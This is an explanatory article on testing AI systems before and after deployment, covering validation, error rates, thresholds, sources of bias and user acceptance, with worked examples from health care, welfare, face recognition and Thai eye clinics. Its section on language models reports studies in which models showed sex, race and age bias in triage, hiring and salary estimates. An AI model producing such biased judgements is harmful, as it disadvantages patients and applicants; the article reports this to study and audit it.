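# Testing AI systems with affected people and real data before deployment: bias, acceptance and fairness audits

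## What a laboratory test shows and what it leaves out

An AI model is a computer program that developers build by fitting it to examples instead of writing out every rule by hand. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are about to get worse, welfare offices use them to pick applications for investigation, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Developers normally test a model in the laboratory first, meaning on stored data or set questions, away from the place where it will run and the people whose cases it will process. A model that fails there is not worth taking further, but passing is not enough to show whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, whether it works on real cases, or whether people will be willing to use it. To find out, an organisation has to keep testing after the laboratory, on live data and with the people concerned.

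### Training and held-out data

Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, such as 50,000 hospital stays, each with the patient's measurements and whether the patient survived. The model uses the measurements to make a prediction. A training procedure compares the prediction with what happened and, if they differ, adjusts numbers inside the model (its weights) to bring the next prediction closer. The procedure runs through the data many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the same basic process for the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which developers train on very large collections of text, images and other material.

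A model can become very good at its own training cases by storing their quirks, which is no help with the next patient. Developers therefore set some of the data aside before training starts and score the model only on this held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. The score itself is an average. For a model $f$ and $n$ held-out cases, each with measurements $x_i$ and a known outcome $y_i$, it is

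$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a rule for how much each mistake costs. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0, so the score is the share of cases the model got wrong. A test made of set questions, such as a medical licensing exam for a chatbot, works the same way.

The outcomes of those $n$ cases are already on file, so the held-out score is useful mainly for estimating the expected error, the average error the model would show over an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for this estimate to be fair. First, the held-out data must be independent of the model. This condition fails if, for example, one patient's scans are in both the training data and the held-out data. Second, there must be enough held-out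 cases. If a model gets 90% of 100 cases right, the margin of error from chance is about six percentage points either way; with 10,000 cases, it is about half a point. A test set of 10,000 may still include only 100 people from a small minority, so the score for that minority is much less certain than the overall score. Third, the cases must all be independent draws from the same distribution.

When researchers randomly split one hospital's records into training and test sets, the two sets closely resemble each other because they come from the same wards, machines and record-keeping habits. The next hospital has different patients and habits, so the test result may not hold there. Researchers call testing on such a split internal validation. External validation, which tests the finished model on data from a different place or period, is much rarer. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025),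 in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 of them (14.7%) had tested the model at a hospital that contributed nothing to its development.

Nearly all of those 84 studies reported the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the new hospital it fell by 0.037 on average, but in about half of the cases the loss exceeded 0.05, and the worst model lost 0.391. A few models did better at the new hospital, probably because the patients there were easier to classify. The average is hard to apply to other hospitals because it covers only models that were retested, and 83.3% of the retested studies used one or both of the same two American databases.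 In prediabetes, retesting has hardly begun. The review *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* counts 110 models, of which 109 had internal validation only. The other model scored 0.590 and 0.523 on two outside groups of patients, and the second score is close to chance.

### Counting the errors

A single score also hides what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose a welfare office tries out a model on 1,000 past applications, and its staff know from full checks that 100 of them contained a serious error. The share of cases that truly have the condition the model looks for is the base rate, here 10%. The model gives each application a probability of containing an error, and the office decides that it would investigate everything at 30% or above. That cut-off is the decision threshold. The result might look like this:

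| | Serious error | No serious error |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) |
| **Not flagged** | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. The model classified 870 of 1,000 applications correctly, an accuracy of 87%, but a program that flagged nobody would have reached 90%. The guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of this problem in screening for rare conditions, where a model can achieve high accuracy by classifying every patient as free of the condition.

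The 90 false positives can be reported as two different rates. The model flagged 90 of the 900 people whose applications were in order, a false positive rate of 10%. Of the 150 people it flagged, 90 had done nothing wrong, a false discovery rate of 60%. A vendor could honestly advertise the first rate, but the people who get a letter from an investigator have more reason to care about the second. The rates differ so much because the base rate of faulty applications is low. Correct applications outnumber them nine to one, so even a modest error rate among correct applications produces more wrong flags than right ones. The gap would widen if faulty applications were rarer. Fairness audits compare such rates between groups.

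If the office lowers the threshold to 10%, the model in this invented case catches 80 of the 100 faulty applications and flags 190 correct ones. It finds 20 more errors than before, but 100 more people are investigated for nothing. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an undeserved investigation is compared with a missed error, which cannot be determined from the data.

Medicine has the same problem with higher stakes. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation. Doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting that up to nine women with a benign tumour will have the extensive operation for every woman with a malignant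 one. Clinicians from several countries discussed the choice and found thresholds from 5% to 40% defensible. At 5%, up to nineteen unnecessary operations are accepted for every necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. Van Calster and colleagues add that patients may also weigh the consequences differently. They reject the common practice of using a statistical formula to set the threshold, which seems right because the formula they criticise treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally serious.

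ADNEX did well on new patients, with an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, but that figure is little help in deciding whether surgeons should use the model. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the women would keep the same rank order. But every woman would then fall below the threshold, and surgeons following the model would avoid the extensive operation even for those with near-certain cancer.

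*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) defines a test as complete for a decision only if any two systems with the same result call for the same decision. If one should be deployed and the other should not, the test has left out something that matters. In a constructed example, error ranges fitted to a benchmark (a standard test) covered 95% of the values measured there. The same method covered only 10% of the values for a second quantity, which mattered for deployment but was not in the benchmark. The example shows that the gap can be very large, but not how often it is. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

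### Users, affected people, bias and acceptance

Much of what a laboratory test leaves out concerns two groups of people, users and affected people. Users operate or consult the system, like a nurse reading a risk score or a caseworker opening a flagged file. Affected people bear the consequences of its outputs. NIST's *Appendix A*, part of the American standards institute's risk-management guide, makes the same distinction and notes that affected people need not interact with the system. The 90 wrongly flagged applicants above, for example, may never learn that a model exists. The groups can overlap, as when someone types symptoms into a health chatbot and acts on the reply, but in hospitals, welfare offices and recruitment they are mostly separate. A developer who consults only caseworkers will therefore usually miss the people on benefits.

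Some definitions of "user" leave out people who are harmed by an AI system but never interact with it. For example, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or benefits from it.

The same document defines bias broadly, as any systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. Bias in this sense is unavoidable and often harmless, since a model that sorts applications has to treat some differently from others. ISO/IEC use the word "unfairness" for bad effects on people. In most public debate, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats or errs about groups of people that puts some at an unjustified disadvantage. This sense is more useful for anyone running a test, but a calculation alone can't establish this kind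 of bias, because somebody has to judge whether the disadvantage is justified. In ISO/IEC's own example, age may be an unacceptable factor in hiring but an essential one in choosing a medical treatment.

Acceptance covers both whether users are willing to rely on the system and whether affected people are willing to be subject to it. Caseworkers may welcome a tool that their clients would reject if asked.

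A system can be accurate, unbiased or accepted without being all three. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an accurate but biased credit model that maximises a lender's profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A fair system can go unused, as when a ward alarm errs equally often for every group of patients but goes off so often that the nurses mute it. A widely used system can also be harmful. If doctors everywhere withhold a treatment from patients for whom a model predicts a bad result, they may make the prediction come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that such a model can go on predicting well while patients do worse.

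### The sequence of tests

No single test would catch all of these failures, so researchers have worked out a sequence in which the model comes step by step closer to real decisions. Medicine has the most detailed versions. In outline:

| Test | Data | Who bears the risk | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Held-out records from the same source as the training data, or set questions | Nobody, as far as the outputs go | Does the model do well on cases like its training cases? |
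| External validation | Stored records from another place or period | Nobody, as far as the outputs go | Does the finished model still work there? |
| Silent trial | Live cases, with the outputs kept from influencing decisions | Nobody through the outputs, though live personal data are in play | Does it work on cases as they arrive, with late and missing data? |
| User trial | Past, simulated or closely supervised live cases | The users who take part; affected people too if the cases are live | What do people do when they see the output? |
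| Pilot | A limited number of live cases, with outputs that count | Affected people within the pilot, and the users | Do decisions and their results improve, and for whom? |
| Monitoring | Live cases after full deployment, with later outcomes and complaints | Everyone subject to the system | Does it stay accurate, fair and accepted as conditions change? |

The risk grows from top to bottom, so it is best to find each fault as early as possible. But each test looks for a different kind of failure, as the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains. External validation can show that a model performs poorly at new sites, but not that laboratory results reach the computer two hours too late. A silent trial would show that delay, but neither test can show that doctors ignore the warning. More stored data will not solve this either. *From scanner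 to scalpel*, a proposal for staged testing in radiology and neurosurgery, observes that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use.

Versions of the sequence differ in detail. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* has a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get AI-assisted prescribing, at the stage where the table has a pilot. *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* recommends a separate test of how many alerts staff can tolerate, before the effect on patients is measured, because alarm fatigue is among the worst failings of monitoring equipment in intensive care. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* calls for ending the pilot with an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop,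 based on criteria fixed in advance. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI for gynaecological cancers, cautions against taking any such sequence too literally, because a tool that outlines tumours on a scan and a model that recommends treatment need partly different evidence.

Few systems have gone through the whole sequence, and written guidance often does not require it. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) examined 46 published frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI and found that only 11.4% called for rigorous validation matched to the intended use. Evidence is even scarcer for the stages in the lower half of the table. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four large databases for empirical work on medical AI after development, including silent trials and monitoring. They included eighteen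 studies and reports, weighted towards radiology, and the direct evidence from live use came mostly from rich countries.

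## Tracing where the bias comes from

The tests described so far can show that a model serves one group worse than another, but the remedy depends on the cause. More data, for example, will not help a model that predicts the wrong thing. Bias can enter when developers choose, in roughly this order, what to predict, whose records to use, which recorded outcomes to trust, which facts about people to use as inputs, and where to set the cut-off. It can also enter after deployment, when the model is applied to different data.

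### The target

Developers can rarely train a model to predict what they care about directly. An employer wants to know who will do good work, but its files contain supervisors' ratings. A police force wants to know where crime happens, but its records show where officers noticed it. The model instead predicts a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. If the proxy differs from the real goal more for some groups than for others, a model can predict the proxy perfectly and still be biased.

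The best-known example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so commercial software scores patients to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

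Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, and their diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function were also worse. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the next year's medical costs, and by that measure it treated the two groups about equally: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors as reasons for the lower spending.

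To measure the damage, they simulated a fairer selection. They took the healthier White patients just above the cut-off and swapped them for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Many people cite this as the effect of choosing a better target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, do. A real change of target had a smaller effect, though still a large one. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest, with these results for patients at or above the 97th percentile:

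| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Most places depended on doctors' judgement, so doctors could have corrected for the bias in the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score had been picked. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among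 Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

A company that checked only how well the software predicted costs would have passed it. The fault shows up when groups with equal scores match on the proxy but differ on the real goal, so the developer needs a second measure of that goal, such as diagnoses and laboratory results alongside the bills. Training the same model on two or three rival targets, and comparing who comes out on top, is also fairly cheap. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name the proxies and explain why they represent the goal, which seems right to me as a minimum for anyone

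 who has to approve such a system.

### The sample

Training lowers the average error across the training data, so a small group has little influence on the model and a group missing from the data has none. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the training cases. Cutting its error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the average by half a percentage point, less than cutting everyone else's error rate from 10% to 9.4% would.

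The 2018 Gender Shades study found that face-analysis software made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men (described in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus write that software that struggles to detect Black faces was probably trained mostly on images of white people.

Newer tests still find gaps between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured how often face-recognition systems wrongly match photos of different people. In seven open systems, the rate for the worst-affected group was 2.8 to 3.6 times the rate for the least affected, and the ratio was slightly higher for images of security-camera quality. In another system the ratio was 8.7. Its error rate was highest for Indian faces, lowest for White faces and in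 between for Black faces, so the pattern is not a simple contrast between dark and light skin. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps persist in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even as the leading products change.

The usual sign of a sampling problem is a higher error rate in a group with few training cases. Often nobody can check for this because the groups weren't recorded. Smiley, Reategui-Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis*, reviewed nine studies from a leading journal, only five of which gave sociodemographic information about the patients. The first step is therefore to count the cases in each group and how many of them have the condition.

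A learning curve can then show whether more data would help. The developer trains the model on, for example, 500 cases from a group, then 1,000, then 2,000, and plots the error each time. If the error is still falling, more cases should help. If it has levelled off but is still higher than for other groups, the fault is more likely in the labels or the measurements. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses such curves in a metric called AEquity, designed to find bias in health data before the data reaches an algorithm.

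### The labels

The label is the recorded outcome that training treats as the truth. It is often somebody's judgement, such as a diagnosis or a performance rating, and it carries that person's prejudices. Smiley and colleagues found that none of the nine cancer studies considered whether clinicians' inconsistencies or stereotypes had affected the data. A developer can check for this by having several experts relabel a sample without knowing the patients' groups. If the new labels differ from the old ones more for one group, the old ones are suspect.

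Labels can also be missing because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes anyone would see, a problem researchers call selective labels. A lender learns whether someone repays only after making the loan, and an employer sees the work only of people it hired (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes are visible only in cases that staff chose to investigate. Amsterdam's welfare model also learned from past investigations.

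Suppose two districts each have 10,000 people on benefits, and 10% of the files in each contain an error. The office investigates 40% of files in the north and 10% in the south, picking at random within each district, and finds 400 errors in the north and 100 in the south. If a developer counts every uninvestigated file as correct, the north appears four times as risky. An office using a model trained on these records would send even more investigators north, which would make the next training set more biased. Leaving out the uninvestigated files would solve the problem here, but only because the office picked at random. Real caseworkers pick files that look suspicious, and they may be quicker to suspect some groups.

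The laboratory score doesn't reveal the bias, because the held-out records have the same gaps as the training records. A better clue is that a group's recorded error rate rises and falls with how often officials check that group. The surest test is to investigate a random sample of files. With 500 files from each district, each error rate could be estimated to within about 2.6 percentage points.

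Courts can't release defendants at random to see who reoffends, so researchers look for substitutes for that experiment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. Standard corrections give extra weight to the kinds of case that are rare among the labelled ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that these corrections often fail, because if officials always turn down a certain kind of case, there are no labelled examples of it to weight. The three researchers propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill some of the gaps, or to check whether the model is unreliable there, although experts may agree because they share a prejudice.

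The judge may also have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. Two defendants with identical data may then differ in ways that matter, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that without further assumptions, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

### Features that stand in for protected traits

Deleting race or sex from the data may not remove bias. The health-care algorithm was biased even though it had no access to race. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that an address often predicts race fairly accurately, and that choice of words can reveal gender or upbringing. A developer can train a second model to predict the deleted trait from the other inputs to see how much information about it remains.

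An accurate guess of a person's group shows that the information is available, but the first model may not use it. Ferrara proposes a stricter check, which splits each prediction into the contributions of individual features and trains an "inspector" to guess the person's group from those contributions alone. If the inspector does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. This can happen even when both groups are selected at the same rate, because a bonus on one feature may cancel a penalty on another. The difference may still be justified, for instance if it comes from education that the job requires.

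Some features mislead for accidental reasons. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. A model can then score well on pneumonia by detecting the mark. If one group of patients mostly attends a clinic without the portable machine, the model will miss more of their pneumonia. This is called shortcut learning, because the model relies on something that goes with the right answer in the laboratory data but has no stable connection to it. Kusner and Loftus warn that most algorithms exploit crude correlations, some of which occur by chance and will not recur.

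Held-out images from the same hospital carry the same mark, so a model that relies on it still scores well in internal validation. Its performance typically drops sharply at a second hospital. The developer can confirm that the model is using the mark by covering that part of the image, or by testing on sick patients without the mark and healthy patients with it.

### The threshold

A model with acceptable scores can still produce very unequal decisions, because the same threshold can be harmless for one group and damaging for another. British police use face-recognition software to compare a photo of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software with photos of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images. In 3,914 searches, the right person was deliberately left out of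 the reference set, so any match above the threshold was false.

At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it was least likely to find Black subjects when they were in the reference set. It found 87% of them, compared with 91% of White and 98% of Asian subjects.

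The choice between such settings is partly a choice about who is put at a disadvantage. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision a month later. Forces had complained about losing leads, as the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that trained staff check every match and that no decision rests on the software alone. A replacement algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between groups, according to the Home Office's summary of a second test, so the trade-off came partly from a weakness in the old product.

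To find a threshold problem, a developer should calculate each group's error rates across the range of plausible thresholds, not just at one. The test cases must also resemble those in use. The National Physical Laboratory used mostly good photos and cautions that the threshold may need adjusting when image quality differs, so its result of zero false matches at 0.9 may not hold for blurred security footage. Separate tests can also disagree. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force paused its live face-recognition cameras after one study found racial bias, although the laboratory's test of the same technology found no statistically significant difference.

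### Change between laboratory and field

A model that was fair in the laboratory can become unfair in use because the data there are different. Researchers call this difference distribution shift and distinguish three kinds. If $x$ is a person's measurements and $y$ is the outcome, then $P(x)$ describes how common each set of measurements is, $P(y)$ is the base rate of the outcome, and $P(y|x)$ is the probability of the outcome for someone with those measurements, which the model estimates.

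The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes when a clinic buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. The model may still be right about familiar cases, but it now has to handle many unfamiliar ones. A developer can check for this change without outcome data by training a simple classifier to tell laboratory records from field records. If it succeeds, the features it relies on show what has changed.

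A change in $P(y|x)$ is harder to spot, because the inputs may look the same. If a welfare office raises the limit on savings, an application that used to contain an error may now be in order. Detecting this requires new outcomes. Auditors can check for it by comparing predicted and observed outcome rates among recent cases with similar scores, separately for each group.

A change in the base rate $P(y)$ can ruin a model's usefulness even if its ability to tell cases apart stays the same. Take a model with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of people who have the condition, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it clears 80% of those who do not. If the base rate is $\pi$, the share of flags that are right is

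$$P(y=1 \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)}$$

In a laboratory data set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, $\pi$ is 50% and the result is $0.40/0.50$, or 80%. In a population where 5% are sick, it is $0.04/0.23$, or 17.4%. Out of 1,000 people in that population, the model correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 190. The same arithmetic applies to two groups within one population. If the condition is common in one group and rare in the other, a flagged person in the first is much more likely to have it, even when sensitivity and specificity are identical for both groups.

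The developer can get the new base rate from a random sample of field cases, then correct the model's probabilities by rescaling the odds. If the base rate drops from 50% to 5%, the developer divides the odds by 19, so a prediction of 80%, or 4 to 1, becomes 4 to 19, which is again 17.4%. The correction works only if sick people in the field still resemble those in the training data, and healthy people do too.

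### Language models

An organisation that buys the kind of language model behind chatbots has made few of these choices itself and usually cannot inspect them. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested such models on emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They found that the models coped better than conventional ones with distribution shift and missing data, but also showed bias by sex and race. The direction of such bias is hard to guess in advance. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

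Hiring has the most evidence, and the bias there differs between older and newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Every later model showed either no clear gap or one in the opposite direction, of up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues think the reversal may be explained by changes in post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text.

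The bias a test finds can depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. Part of the cause was wording, since the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic". When the researchers made the wording identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer therefore has to test the exact task and instructions it plans to use. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working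 when combined with realistic context, leaving gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

A recruiter who reviews the output may not catch such a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

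With open models, researchers can trace a bias to a stage of development by comparing versions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten models before and after post-training, across 76 occupations. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, whom they could identify by graduation year. For one family of models, the paper traces the change step by step. The age bias arose in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and the same step brought the greatest improvement in choosing applicants by their skills and experience. Post-training also made the ten models agree more with one another, and the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. An employer testing a single model would not see this effect, because it arises only when many employers use similar models.

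## Finding out why people reject or misuse a system

An employer can remove every measurable bias from a hiring model and still gain nothing if recruiters ignore its output. Recruiters may also follow the model when it is plainly wrong. How to fix either problem depends on its cause. Some causes are practical, such as the system adding work or delivering results too late. Others are beliefs about how good the system is, which may be mistaken. Some people also object in principle, and would do so even if the system never made an error.

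The right fix depends on why people reject or misuse a system. If a nurse avoids it because her computer takes a minute to upload each photo, a faster internet connection may help, but a training course on accuracy will not. A faster connection will also not persuade someone who thinks no machine should judge them. The simplest way to tell these causes apart is to watch people at work, remove one obstacle at a time and see whether their behaviour changes. Objections of principle are easier to find by asking people whether they would still refuse a system that was always right. Those who say yes are objecting to something other than its error rate.

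### Eleven eye clinics in Thailand

Practical causes are easy to miss from a laboratory, as Google found when it took an eye-disease model to Thailand. The model detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country has only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses therefore photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google's model had detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

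*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened when nurses began to use the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients, and interviewed the nurses about what they expected from the system and, later, how it had worked out.

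Before the system arrived, most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal eye but not to judge how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually got the results one or two weeks later. Some sent abnormal-looking images by instant message, hoping for a quick reply. The nurses had good reasons to want the AI to succeed. They hoped it would back them up in front of doctors who dismissed their assessments ("They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues) and teach them to read the images better.

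Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image. Some spent time retaking or editing images so the system would accept them.

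Slow connections made things worse. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only ten people in two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* adds that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an on-the-spot referral could require time, money and a long journey. In a log of how many patients used the system, those refusals would look like distrust of AI rather than concern about the burden of a referral.

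The researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Google later held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites. None of these changes required the model to detect disease better. When the system worked well, it sped up screening. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients did not much care whether a person or an AI read their images, and cared more about what the visit would be like.

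Observation and interviews are good ways to find causes like these, but they cannot measure how much each one reduces use. To measure that, Google would have had to change one thing at a time, such as the lighting in half of the clinics, and compare the results.

### How the same system could score 94.7%

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), published two years after the fieldwork, reports results that look much better. This was probably the accuracy study that the fieldwork accompanied. Nine Thai primary-care sites screened patients with Google's system between December 2018 and March 2020, and 7,651 patients were eligible for the analysis. For sight-threatening disease, the system was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the regional retina specialists who read the same images. The system found 91.4% of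 the patients with such disease, and the specialists found 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without it.

The two results are compatible because the accuracy figure only compares the system's classifications with those of an expert panel. It leaves out the queue at 6 a.m., the minute and a half per upload and the wasted journey to another town. An accuracy figure can also leave out rejected images. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, and the system rejects 200 of the photos. If its accuracy on the rest is 95%, only 760 of the 1,000 patients go home with a correct answer. The sites in the Thai study referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, a number that combines people with signs of disease or poor eyesight and people whose photos the system could not read.

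Specialists also checked every image in the study. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the study could not show how much specialist time the system would save in ordinary use. In a comment published with the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee similarly call the expected benefits, such as more patients turning up for their referrals, "implied but unproven". They also note that a patient with a correct diagnosis may still have no specialist to go to. Google Research now reports that patients in its partner programmes get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. That is encouraging, but it is a best-case time and does not show how many images the system rejects.

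Convenience can also make people more likely to use AI. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening at their ordinary clinic completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral to an eye-care provider. A plausible reason is that the AI group did not have to make a second appointment.

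An organisation can estimate some of the extra work before anyone uses the system. The same review reports a test of eight commercial eye-screening systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. Each system found at least 95.8% of cases of the most dangerous form of the disease, but the systems also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people without visible disease. If England used such a system to decide which images human graders need to see, the best of the eight would reduce the graders' caseload by about 77% and the worst by about 26%. A buyer who compared only detection rates would miss this difference, and staff who got the worst system would have good reason to complain about it.

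### What people believe about algorithms

Research on users' beliefs often starts from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s for office software. In the model, people's intention to use a system depends on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would help them do their job better, and perceived ease of use is the belief that it would take little effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, because an awkward tool takes time away from the job. Researchers usually measure both beliefs by asking people how much they agree with statements about the system.

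The model fits the Thai clinics fairly well, because the nurses expected the system to be useful and then found it hard to use. But it covers only users, so it is little help in understanding benefit claimants or job applicants. It also focuses on explaining what increases use, whether or not the system deserves to be used.

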